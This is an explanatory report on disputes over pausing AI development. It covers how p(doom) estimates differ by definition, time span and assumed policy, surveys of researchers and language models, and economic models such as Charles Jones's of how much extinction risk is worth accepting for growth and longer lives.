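# Risk Size and Risk Acceptability in Disputes over Slowing AI

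## The size of a risk and its acceptability

AI companies, researchers and politicians disagree about whether to slow the development of advanced AI. Some want a slowdown, which reduces the pace of development without halting it. Others want a pause, which deliberately halts frontier AI development (work on the most capable models) for a set or open-ended period. Supporters of both argue mostly from the danger of a catastrophe, and many people in the field put a number on that danger. This number, called catastrophe probability or p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The exact outcome and time span vary from speaker to speaker. In September 2026, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026) quoted this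 remark in *Stop trusting the extinction math* to attack such figures.

A person's estimate of the risk does not determine whether that person supports a pause. Someone who puts the probability at 20% might oppose a pause because she expects development to continue elsewhere, so the world would lose some of AI's benefits and face the same danger. Someone who puts it at 1% might support a pause because he thinks a short delay would sacrifice almost nothing and would halve even that small risk. Neither has made a mistake in logic, even though each favours the policy one might have expected of the other.

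Real disputes can look like this too. In 2023 the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a written debate on pausing AI. According to *Pause For Thought*, blogger Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether one was achievable, and whether it would make things better or worse. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) accepted all of the observations and most of the concerns in a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace frontier development, but was still strongly opposed.

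### Measuring a risk and accepting it

How large a risk is and whether it is worth taking are separate questions, though readers can easily confuse them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once wrote that he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 0.02 in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook this figure, which he called his "Faust parameter", for his estimate of the danger from AI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson pointed out that he had never said that. He then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction, and also put it at about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

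The two figures are equal, but they describe different things. The Faust parameter is close to what this report calls an acceptance threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person would still choose to go ahead with advanced AI. New evidence about AI systems could double Aaronson's estimate without changing his threshold.

The distinction grew out of research on industrial hazards. In his 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, the engineer Chauncey Starr set out to measure how much accidental death a society accepts in return for a given benefit. He reasoned that society had reached acceptable balances between risk and benefit by trial, error and correction, so accident records should reveal them. His data suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that the risk it accepts rises roughly with the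 cube of the benefit. On this account, a risk's acceptability depended on more than its size.

Starr's exact numbers did not hold up well. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted his data and found that the risk in voluntary activities rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit. For involuntary activities they found roughly a sixth power, but from only three usable points. Starr had also put the yearly benefit of electricity at about $1,000 a person, while another reasonable method gave at most about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control over a risk affects its acceptance, but they objected to deriving a precise law of acceptance from historical statistics.

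William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) turned the distinction into a division of labour. In *Public safety*, a *Physics Today* editorial on the book, Davis (1976) explained that scientists and engineers can measure or estimate risk but cannot evaluate safety. The public or its representatives must decide whether the risk is acceptable. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) gave US regulators a similar vocabulary, worked out mainly for chemicals that might cause cancer. Risk assessment uses the factual base to define a hazard's health effects. Risk management chooses among policy alternatives, taking social, economic and political concerns into account. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two conceptually distinct but advised against housing them in separate organisations, because they interact in practice. It also conceded that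 assessment itself involves some policy choices, because assessors have to choose among possible inferences where data are lacking.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues added, in their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981), that people choose among options and take on whatever risks come with the option they pick. Fischhoff (1994), in an article also called *Acceptable Risk*, gave everyday examples. A driver will take the added risk of overtaking a slow car if the gain seems worth it. The same driver may reduce risk by waiting until well after the bars have closed to drive home, if waiting is little trouble. No single level of acceptable risk explains both decisions, and Fischhoff suggested that it might be best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk". For AI, this means that nobody can say whether a 10% risk is acceptable without knowing the alternative and its drawbacks.

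### A rule for judging a pause

A simple rule brings in both. A pause is worthwhile if the pause effect times the loss from catastrophe exceeds the forgone benefits:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > B

Here p₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the pause and p₁ the probability with it. The pause effect, p₀ − p₁, is negative if the pause makes catastrophe more likely, for example by letting less careful developers catch up. L is the loss from catastrophe, measured against a future in which AI arrives without delay and goes well. B is the benefits forgone because AI arrives later or never, such as income, health and life-years. L and B must be in the same units, whether lives, money or some measure of welfare.

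B is an expected value. If a delay causes a loss of d in a world where AI goes well, and no extra loss in a world that ends in catastrophe anyway, then B = (1 − p₁) × d. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely should therefore give less weight to the benefits of haste, because there is a fair chance that nobody would be alive to enjoy them.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians can cut the extinction risk from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is the left-hand multiplication, 0.001 times a world population of more than eight billion, if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. Gowers was defending research on AI safety, which takes little beyond the researchers' time, so the burden, B, hardly mattered. For a pause, B may be large, and it would have to be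 weighed against the same eight million lives.

Dividing both sides of the rule by L shows that the pause effect must exceed B/L. The overall catastrophe probability p₀ is not in this inequality and matters only as an upper limit on the pause effect, because a pause cannot remove more risk than there is. If p₀ is below B/L, the pause cannot satisfy the rule. If it is above B/L, the answer depends on how much of the risk the pause removes.

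Values enter mainly through L and B. On a person-affecting view, a choice is judged only by its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever is chosen. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count, even if their existence depends on the choice, and L can become enormous. The discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits lose weight relative to present ones, reduces the value of anything far off. The curvature of utility (γ) describes how fast extra consumption or extra life-years lose value as a person has more of them. For consumption, γ = 1 in the usual formula means that each doubling adds the same amount of welfare, and at higher values each further doubling adds less. A high γ lowers B because the riches that AI might bring to people who are already comfortable count for less.

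### Four people, one rule

Four people apply the rule. Each puts the loss from catastrophe at 100, so removing one percentage point of risk is worth 1.

| Person | Risk without pause | Risk with pause | Gain from pausing | Forgone benefits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 15% | 5 | 2 | Pause |
| B | 20% | 15% | 5 | 8 | No pause |
| C | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | Pause |
| D | 20% | 20% | 0 | 2 | No pause |

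A and B agree on every probability but disagree about how much harm a delay would do, perhaps because B expects AI to cure diseases soon, or because B gives more weight to the people who would die waiting. The first reason is a forecast and the second is a value judgment, and we can't tell from B's figure of 8 which one explains the disagreement. A and D agree on the present danger and on the harm of delay, but disagree about whether a pause would do anything. D may be appalled by a 20% risk and still think a pause would not help, so it would be wrong to say that D finds the risk acceptable.

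C has the lowest estimate of the four but wants the same policy as A. A survey that recorded only the first column would group A, B and D together and put C on the opposite side.

The table also shows which arguments could change each person's verdict. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the dispute. D's crux is how much a pause would reduce the risk. D would support a pause if convinced that it removes more than two percentage points of risk. Persuading D that the risk is 40% rather than 20% would not change D's verdict if D believes it would also be 40% with a pause. B would need a reduction of more than eight points, or a lower cost. C would stop supporting the pause if its cost rose above 0.5, an amount that would matter little to A.

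### Now, later or never

All four people are deciding when to build advanced AI, given that someone will build it eventually. Even the same person would need different numbers to choose between building it now and never building it. Never building it removes the entire probability of a catastrophe from AI, but also forgoes every benefit AI would ever have brought.

Suppose A values all of that at 50. Giving up AI for good would then gain 20 and lose 50, so A would rather launch. In that choice, A's acceptance threshold is 50/100, or 50%, far above the 20% risk A expects. But A also supports the pause in the table, which gains 5 and loses 2. Someone can have a high acceptance threshold and still want to wait, because waiting gives up only a small part of what AI offers.

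Alexander reasoned along these lines in his Astral Codex Ten post. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI ends up dead or in steep decline within 100 years at more than 50%. The second figure includes social decline as well as extinction, so the two do not cover the same outcomes, but he saw them as a strong reason against never building AI. Under the rule, protection from such other dangers counts as a forgone benefit. He thought short, carefully designed pauses could improve the odds a lot without adding much to the risk of collapse, and he did not conclude that development should speed up.

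The two choices merge if a pause might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) accepts that there is a moderate existential risk but opposes a pause because it would break the momentum of investment, restarting would be hard, and superintelligence might never come. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, finds this worry strange. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she rates the risk of an extremely long stop as low and compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

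By A's numbers, a pause that ends on schedule has a net value of 3 (a gain of 5 minus a loss of 2), while one that becomes permanent has a net value of −30 (a gain of 20 minus a loss of 50). If q is the probability that the pause becomes permanent, the expected value of the pause is 3(1 − q) − 30q, which falls to zero when q is 1/11, or about 9%. Someone with A's view of the danger could therefore oppose the pause because of a one-in-ten chance that it never ends. That chance would not worry someone who valued advanced AI at less than 20, because they would consider even a permanent pause a good result.

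### What the rule leaves out

Governments routinely weigh total risks against total benefits. *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* describes this as very likely the most used economic method in the United States for judging technological projects, and a favourite target of philosophers and environmentalists. One of their complaints is about who bears the loss. Fischhoff objected that total benefits can exceed total risks while some people are made miserable, and that the usual defence, that the winners could compensate the losers, does not require them to do so. He proposed a stricter test, under which a technology's benefits must outweigh its risks for every member of society. The rule above leaves out that test, as well as consent and any rights that no sum of benefits may override. A person can accept every number in A's row and still hold that nobody is entitled to impose a 15% risk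 of extinction on people who never agreed to it.

Other people distrust the arithmetic itself. Shendruk argues that p(doom) figures are not based on data and get their authority from looking scientific. If that is right, multiplying such a figure by an enormous loss gives an answer that looks exact but is mostly guesswork. Some will reply that deciding whether to pause or carry on requires a guess about the danger anyway, and that a stated guess is easier to criticise than a hidden one. But a person may also reject expected value on principle, for example by refusing any gamble with extinction, however good the odds.

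Finally, the inputs may not be independent. L and B both rise with how good a future with AI looks, because a better future means more to lose in a catastrophe and more to miss with each year of delay. The probabilities may also depend on the values. Someone may come to believe that the danger is small because they badly want the benefits of AI, or that it is large because they dislike the technology. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. If this happens, A and B might report different probabilities because they value the benefits differently, and their disagreement about values would appear in the table as a disagreement about facts.

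## What a reported catastrophe probability measures

Judging a pause requires both the probability of catastrophe without it and the probability with it. Published estimates are often neither. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) collected well-known estimates ranging from 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen). They warned that such numbers are hard to compare because many people give no time span, people mean different things by "doom", and the estimates depend heavily on how each person expects AI to develop and institutions to respond.

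A gap of ten or twenty points between estimates near the middle of the list may reflect different definitions rather than a disagreement, though no choice of definition would reconcile Yampolskiy with Andreessen. Grey and Segerie give 46% for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. This was his 2023 probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He reached it by adding 22% for an AI takeover, 9% for mass death by other routes such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia. He put the chance that most humans die within those ten years at 20%. Either figure could accurately be quoted as his p(doom).

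### Which outcomes count

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four outcomes in *AI Survival Stories*. Extinction ends human life. In near-extinction, the population shrinks drastically for thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. In a mere loss of control, AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. *AI Survival Stories* counts the first three as doom and points out that a stricter definition gives a lower probability.

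Suppose that two people, E and F, agree exactly on how likely AI is to bring about each of the following futures.

| Future | Probability | Does E count it? | Does F count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans go extinct | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| The population collapses and stays tiny for thousands of years | 3% | No | Yes |
| AI systems run the world and people can no longer make meaningful choices | 12% | No | Yes |
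| A human dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent | 5% | No | Yes |
| None of these | 75% | No | No |
| **Reported p(doom)** | | **5%** | **25%** |

E and F would accept the same bets about the future, but one reports five times the risk the other does. The definition in *AI Survival Stories* covers the first three rows, so under it both would report 20%. Grey and Segerie also count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, which would bring both to 25%. Research on AI could not close the gap between their reports, because E and F have no factual disagreement.

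A reported probability can depend on which causes it counts, as well as which outcomes. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong post, puts p(doom) at 2.6%, counting only cases where misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) kills or disempowers everyone. The post also gives a probability of about 8% that people's use of AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Someone with the same beliefs who counted both causes would report about 10%.

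Deciding what belongs on the list is partly a value judgement. Most definitions include extinction and anything "comparably" or "similarly" bad, and we cannot learn what is comparably bad by forecasting. Someone who prizes self-government may think the third row nearly as bad as the first, while someone who thinks a safe and comfortable life without power is still well worth living will not. The usual line between a catastrophe and an existential catastrophe also depends on values. Grey and Segerie call a catastrophe existential if humanity can never recover its full potential, so a disaster that killed a third of the population would not be existential if civilisation later recovered. That line makes more sense to someone who cares about the distant future than to someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

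When a question leaves these judgements open, respondents make their own. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for existential risk leaders, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. One respondent did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's remained. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Some people go further and would welcome AI successors.

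The choice of definition affects the decision about a pause if one multiplies the reported probability by a single loss. If extinction is a loss of 100, E's figure gives an expected loss of 5. F's gives 25, which treats a permanent dictatorship as being as bad as extinction. It is safer to give each future its own loss. If E and F both rate the four bad futures at 100, 90, 50 and 30, the expected loss is 5 + 2.7 + 6 + 1.5, or 15.2. If E then decides that life under AI rule is a loss of only 10 rather than 50, E's total falls to 10.4, and the gap between E and F comes from their values rather than their definitions.

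News reports blur outcomes too. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Christiano speaks of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The statement contains no number, and loss of control need not mean mass death. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%.

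### The time span

The estimate of more than 10% from Anthropic's head of alignment science covered the next decade. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, omitted the time frame. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% risk per decade would mean about 65% over a century, while a 10% risk per century would mean about 1% per decade. Without the time frame, a reader might well think the estimate agrees with one of 10% for the whole century. Many people instead expect the danger to peak around the arrival of very capable AI, in which case they need to say when they expect that to happen.

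Some estimates cover a period that begins with an event instead of on a fixed date. Christiano's 46% covers the ten years after powerful AI first exists. Someone who expects no such AI before 2060 could accept that figure and still see almost no chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

A fixed deadline can also make a pause look more effective than it is. If a ten-year pause only postponed the danger, the probability of catastrophe by 2050 would fall because some of the risk would move past 2050, but the probability of catastrophe at any time would stay the same. Someone who values ten more years of life would still call the pause a gain, while someone who cares only about whether humanity survives at all would say it had achieved nothing.

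### Whether the number counts on a response

Most people who state a p(doom) mean an all-things-considered forecast, which includes their guess about what governments and companies will do. Cappelen and colleagues make this explicit in a model where humanity survives if at least one of four safeguards works: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the AI systems' goals keep them from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. To get p(doom), they multiply the probabilities that each safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Because a ban is one of the safeguards, thinking a ban is more likely lowers a person's p(doom).

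The same thing happens with a pause. Let q be the probability that a pause happens. A person's overall forecast is then

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

Suppose someone puts the risk without a pause (p₀) at 16%, the risk with one (p₁) at 4%, and q at one half. She then reports the average, 10%. A reader who mistakes this for the risk without a pause will think that a pause removes 6 percentage points of risk, when she believes it removes 12. If the benefits lost by pausing are worth 8 points of risk, a pause is worthwhile on her estimates, but the reader will conclude that it isn't.

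It would be a worse mistake for the reader to argue that the pause is unnecessary because a 10% risk is tolerable. The forecaster's 10% estimate assumes an even chance of a pause, and her estimate without one is 16%. A forecast that already includes the chance of a policy does not measure the risk of going without it.

People's p(doom) can also differ because they disagree about politics. If two people both put the risk at the same 16% without a pause and 4% with one, the one who thinks a pause is 90% likely reports 5.2%, and the one who thinks it is 10% likely reports 14.8%. They agree about the technology and about what a pause would do, so the second person's higher figure reflects greater pessimism about governments rather than greater fear of AI.

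Christiano gave figures of both kinds. He put the probability of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, all things considered, and at about 50% if nobody makes any effort to prevent one. He also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, since companies have commercial reasons to make their products controllable. More generally, anyone who states a risk without a response has to say which responses are missing.

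The gap between the two conditional forecasts may not equal the effect of a pause. Governments may be most likely to pause after a frightening accident, in worlds where AI has turned out to be especially dangerous. The risk in those worlds could then be high even though the pause lowered it. A good question would have forecasters estimate the risk with and without a pause, starting from the same situation.

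### What researchers answered in 2023

The best-known survey on the subject, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the details matter. In October 2023, it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. It randomly assigned respondents one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

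| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. None of the questions specified what governments or companies would do.

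The second question produced higher answers than the first, although it should not have, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome. The 3.2-point gap between the means is more than two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and a smaller survey in 2022 found a gap in the same direction. Perhaps naming a specific mechanism made the danger easier to picture. The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two points and did not change the median. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the risk falls within a century, or paid little attention to the time span.

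Nearly all respondents also answered a fourth question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among long-run outcomes for humanity from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. One would expect a higher figure than in the first question, because the category is broader and the question assumes powerful AI. The figure may be lower because respondents had to divide up 100%, and because some may not regard permanent disempowerment as extremely bad. The trend also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the first extinction question barely changed.

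Grace and colleagues cite a much larger wording effect, from an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The much lower estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts, the group behind the researcher survey, replies in its *FAQ* that someone who really meant a tiny fraction of a percent would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a fair reason to think the answers are sincere, but it doesn't show that they are precise, and AI Impacts itself calls them rough estimates.

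AI Impacts also concedes that the survey cannot separate extinction from disempowerment, and that some evidence suggests literal extinction was only a small part of what respondents had in mind. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. It is more accurate to say that the median researcher gave about 5% to a group of outcomes that includes extinction. Committed activists among the respondents do not explain this result, because the median was the same for those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of such machines.

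### Surveys since then

These answers are now three years old, and no later survey directly replaces them. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but in October 2025 still described the results as coming soon. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development, but this is a policy preference rather than an estimate of risk.

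The newer risk estimates are higher, and they come from groups with a special interest in the subject. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that three-quarters of its forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. In the 2023 researcher survey, 38% gave at least 10% on a similar question. Epoch AI describes its forecasters as mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. The Summit on Existential Security is also the kind of meeting that people who doubt the danger rarely attend. The 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

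The highest figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The survey reused the first of the 2023 questions, but respondents were told to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range in about an hour.

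The jump from 5% to around 50% has several possible explanations. The new assumption removes the policy response that many people count on, and Kestin and Soares think it may have pushed answers up. They also offered ranges instead of asking for a number, more than two years had passed, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with that title. Only a survey that randomly assigned the two wordings to the same kind of people could show how much the assumption matters. The newer surveys show that concern is high among people close to the subject, but not whether AI researchers in general have raised their estimates since 2023.

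### The same question put to 241 language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first of the 2023 questions, word for word. He ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the human researchers gave answers from 0% to 70%.

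The models almost certainly did not reach their answers independently, which makes their close agreement less impressive. They learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably included the survey question and its published results, and developers then trained them further in similar ways. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by that later training.

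A simple model shows why the number of systems adds so little. Suppose that each answer equals the best-supported estimate, plus an error that all the models share, plus an error peculiar to that model. Averaging over many models cancels the peculiar errors and leaves the shared one untouched. The spread of the answers cannot reveal the shared error either, because it moves every answer by the same amount. If a fraction ρ of the variance in the errors is shared, n models carry as much information as

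n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 241 models and ρ = 0.5, that is about two. Even with ρ = 0.1, it is fewer than ten. Nobody knows the real value of ρ, but the overlap in training gives good reason to think it is high.

Two of Kauk's results suggest that models may be doing more than repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13% at the expensive end. Newer models also agreed with each other more closely than older ones. Kauk considers whether recent models might draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but newer models may just share more training data, including more published estimates. He suggests testing whether the answers persist in models trained without those estimates. If they did, the agreement would be stronger evidence.

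The question's ambiguities also carry over to the models' answers. The question gives no time span, makes no assumption about policy and combines extinction with disempowerment, so two answers of 10% may describe different futures. People who ask a chatbot won't see these ambiguities. They will get a figure near 10% from almost any model and may mistake this agreement for a consensus, which human experts have never reached.

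## Trading catastrophe risk against growth and longer lives

Even if we knew the precise probability of an AI catastrophe, we would still need a threshold to judge whether the risk was acceptable. Some people simply state one. Economists have tried to calculate it from how much richer and healthier AI would make people, and how much those gains would be worth to them. Their answers range from 0.001% to nearly 100%. Much of that range comes from the values they use for the curvature of utility (how quickly extra money matters less as people get richer) and for a year of life, which seldom come up in public arguments about AI.

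### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In his blog post *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson wrote that he might accept a 2% risk in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this figure his Faust parameter, after the scholar of legend who trades his soul for knowledge. He wrote the post while Microsoft's new chatbot was alarming its first users.

His main reasons were curiosity and wonder. He thought any system smart enough to be frightening would also be smart enough to prove theorems that people can't, and he imagined it settling the Riemann hypothesis, quantum gravity and the nature of consciousness. He would refuse the answers if humanity were sure to die immediately afterwards. He also thought people who fight a technology can do great harm while feeling certain they are right. His example was the campaign against nuclear power, which he blamed for the world's reliance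 on fossil fuels.

One reader accepted Aaronson's threshold but objected in the comments that nobody could reasonably put the danger from AI below about 30%, so Aaronson should have opposed it. Aaronson later estimated the risk at about 2%, right at his threshold. But that threshold, his Faust parameter, accounts only for the knowledge AI might bring. He also hoped that AI would help with other dangers, and he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even before AI. If he had counted protection from nuclear war and climate change among the benefits, his threshold would presumably have been higher.

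Aaronson did not derive the 0.02 from anything, so it is hard to say why it should be 2% rather than 0.2% or 20%.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

The economist Charles Jones derived thresholds of this kind in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper that became a journal article in 2024. In his first model, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g but has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount forever.

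Jones needs a dollar value for life to compare deaths with income. US policymakers value the life of an average American at about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, that is $250,000 a year. Jones put average annual consumption at $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

Now suppose that AI adds 10% to consumption each year at a yearly risk of 1%. Running it for one more year costs 1% of something worth six years of consumption, which is 6% of consumption, and gains 10%. Society should carry on. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop. In general, it should run the AI until

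v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, in years of consumption, for people who consume c. The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they multiply the cost and the benefit equally.

Society stops eventually because v rises as people get richer. Another dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, while another year of life means at least as much. How fast v rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Jones writes the welfare of a year of life as

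u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

with ln c in place of the last term when γ = 1. Death counts as zero, today's average consumption is c = 1, and he picks the constant ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today.

A year of average life today has a welfare of 6 whether γ is 1 or 2. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds about 0.7, without limit. With γ = 2, doubling consumption raises welfare only to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and infinite consumption raises it to 7. Someone with γ = 2 who already lives like an average American therefore thinks unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better, and will not risk much to get it.

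These are Jones's results for 10% growth and a yearly risk of 1%:

| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, all three stop immediately, because a year of life is already worth 6 and the ratio g/δ is only 5. So if two people both have γ = 1, but one puts the yearly risk at 1% and the other at 2%, the first would run AI for forty years and the second would not run it at all. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration, and that both are surely within our range of uncertainty.

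The 33% figure also depends on the yearly risk. If that risk were 0.5%, a society with γ = 1 would run AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of about 50%, because each unit of risk would bring more growth.

The value of a year of life relative to consumption can also reverse the result. In a later paper, Jones put average consumption at $56,000, which makes a year of life valued at $250,000 worth only about 4.5 years of consumption. Because this is less than 5, even an AI with a yearly risk of 2% would be worth running for a while. Income matters for the same reason. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of her consumption and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept at most 0.8%. Jones observes that poorer people have more to gain from such a gamble and should be more willing to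 take it.

### Launching once or never

Jones's second model is a launch-or-never choice. Launching AI brings a single, immediate risk that everyone dies. If they survive, people enjoy faster growth for ever and perhaps longer lives. Launching is worthwhile if the probability of survival times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it, so the acceptance threshold is

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI)

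Welfare here is the discounted sum of everyone's utility over all future years. With γ = 2, it comes to

W = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

for each person alive at the start. The rate r is the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the mortality rate. Births lower r because each new person's welfare counts, and deaths raise it. Jones sets r at 2%. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and W is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI and 10% growth, W is about 342. Dividing 325 by 342 gives 95.1%, so the threshold is 4.9%.

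Suppose AI also cures enough diseases to cut mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Then r falls to 1.5%, W rises to 458, and the threshold rises to 29%.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the calculation) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
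| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2 or 3, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption barely raises the highest acceptable extinction risk, while halving mortality raises it several-fold. This is because extra wealth has diminishing returns and extra years of life do not. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as being in the same units. With γ = 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing and treats as a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

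The table shows that a change in either the estimated risk or the tolerance for it can reverse the decision. Someone with γ = 2 who expects AI to bring growth but not longer lives should launch if she puts the risk at 4% and refuse if she puts it at 6%. If she had γ = 3, she should refuse even at 4%. If she comes to expect that AI will also halve mortality, she should launch at any risk below 29%, which includes 16%, the average answer in the 2023 researcher survey.

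That last change does not come from her values. An acceptance threshold depends on forecasts about medicine and growth as well as on temperament. Two people with identical values may have thresholds of 4.9% and 29% because one is more hopeful about curing cancer.

On Jones's assumptions with γ = 2, launching AI a year later lowers welfare by only about 0.2%, or 0.6% if AI would halve mortality. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by roughly that many percentage points. Someone prepared to launch at a risk of 25% could sensibly wait a year to reduce it to 24%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since built a model of when to launch, based on the life expectancy of people now alive.

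### Giving the future more weight

Caring more about the distant future makes extinction a greater loss, but Jones finds that it lowers the risk people would accept only if AI does not lengthen lives. In the case of infinite consumption, he lowers the discount rate minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. With mortality unchanged, the threshold falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. The threshold approaches zero as r does, because the future at stake becomes endless and even infinite consumption improves it only slightly.

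If AI also halves mortality, the thresholds rise to about 91% for both values of γ, because r is 0.55% without AI but only 0.05% with it. At γ = 2, welfare is about 1,230 without AI and 14,000 with it, a gain large enough to justify a very high risk of catastrophe.

The 91% should not be taken too literally, because Jones chose −0.45% to bring r close to zero while keeping the sums finite, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge result. If the discount rate equalled the birth rate, the same formula would give about 52%. He also holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. To show that the basic result does not depend on this assumption, he considers a world where the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespans eventually doubles the population, and someone who adds up everyone's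 welfare would accept a risk of up to 50% in exchange.

### Much lower thresholds

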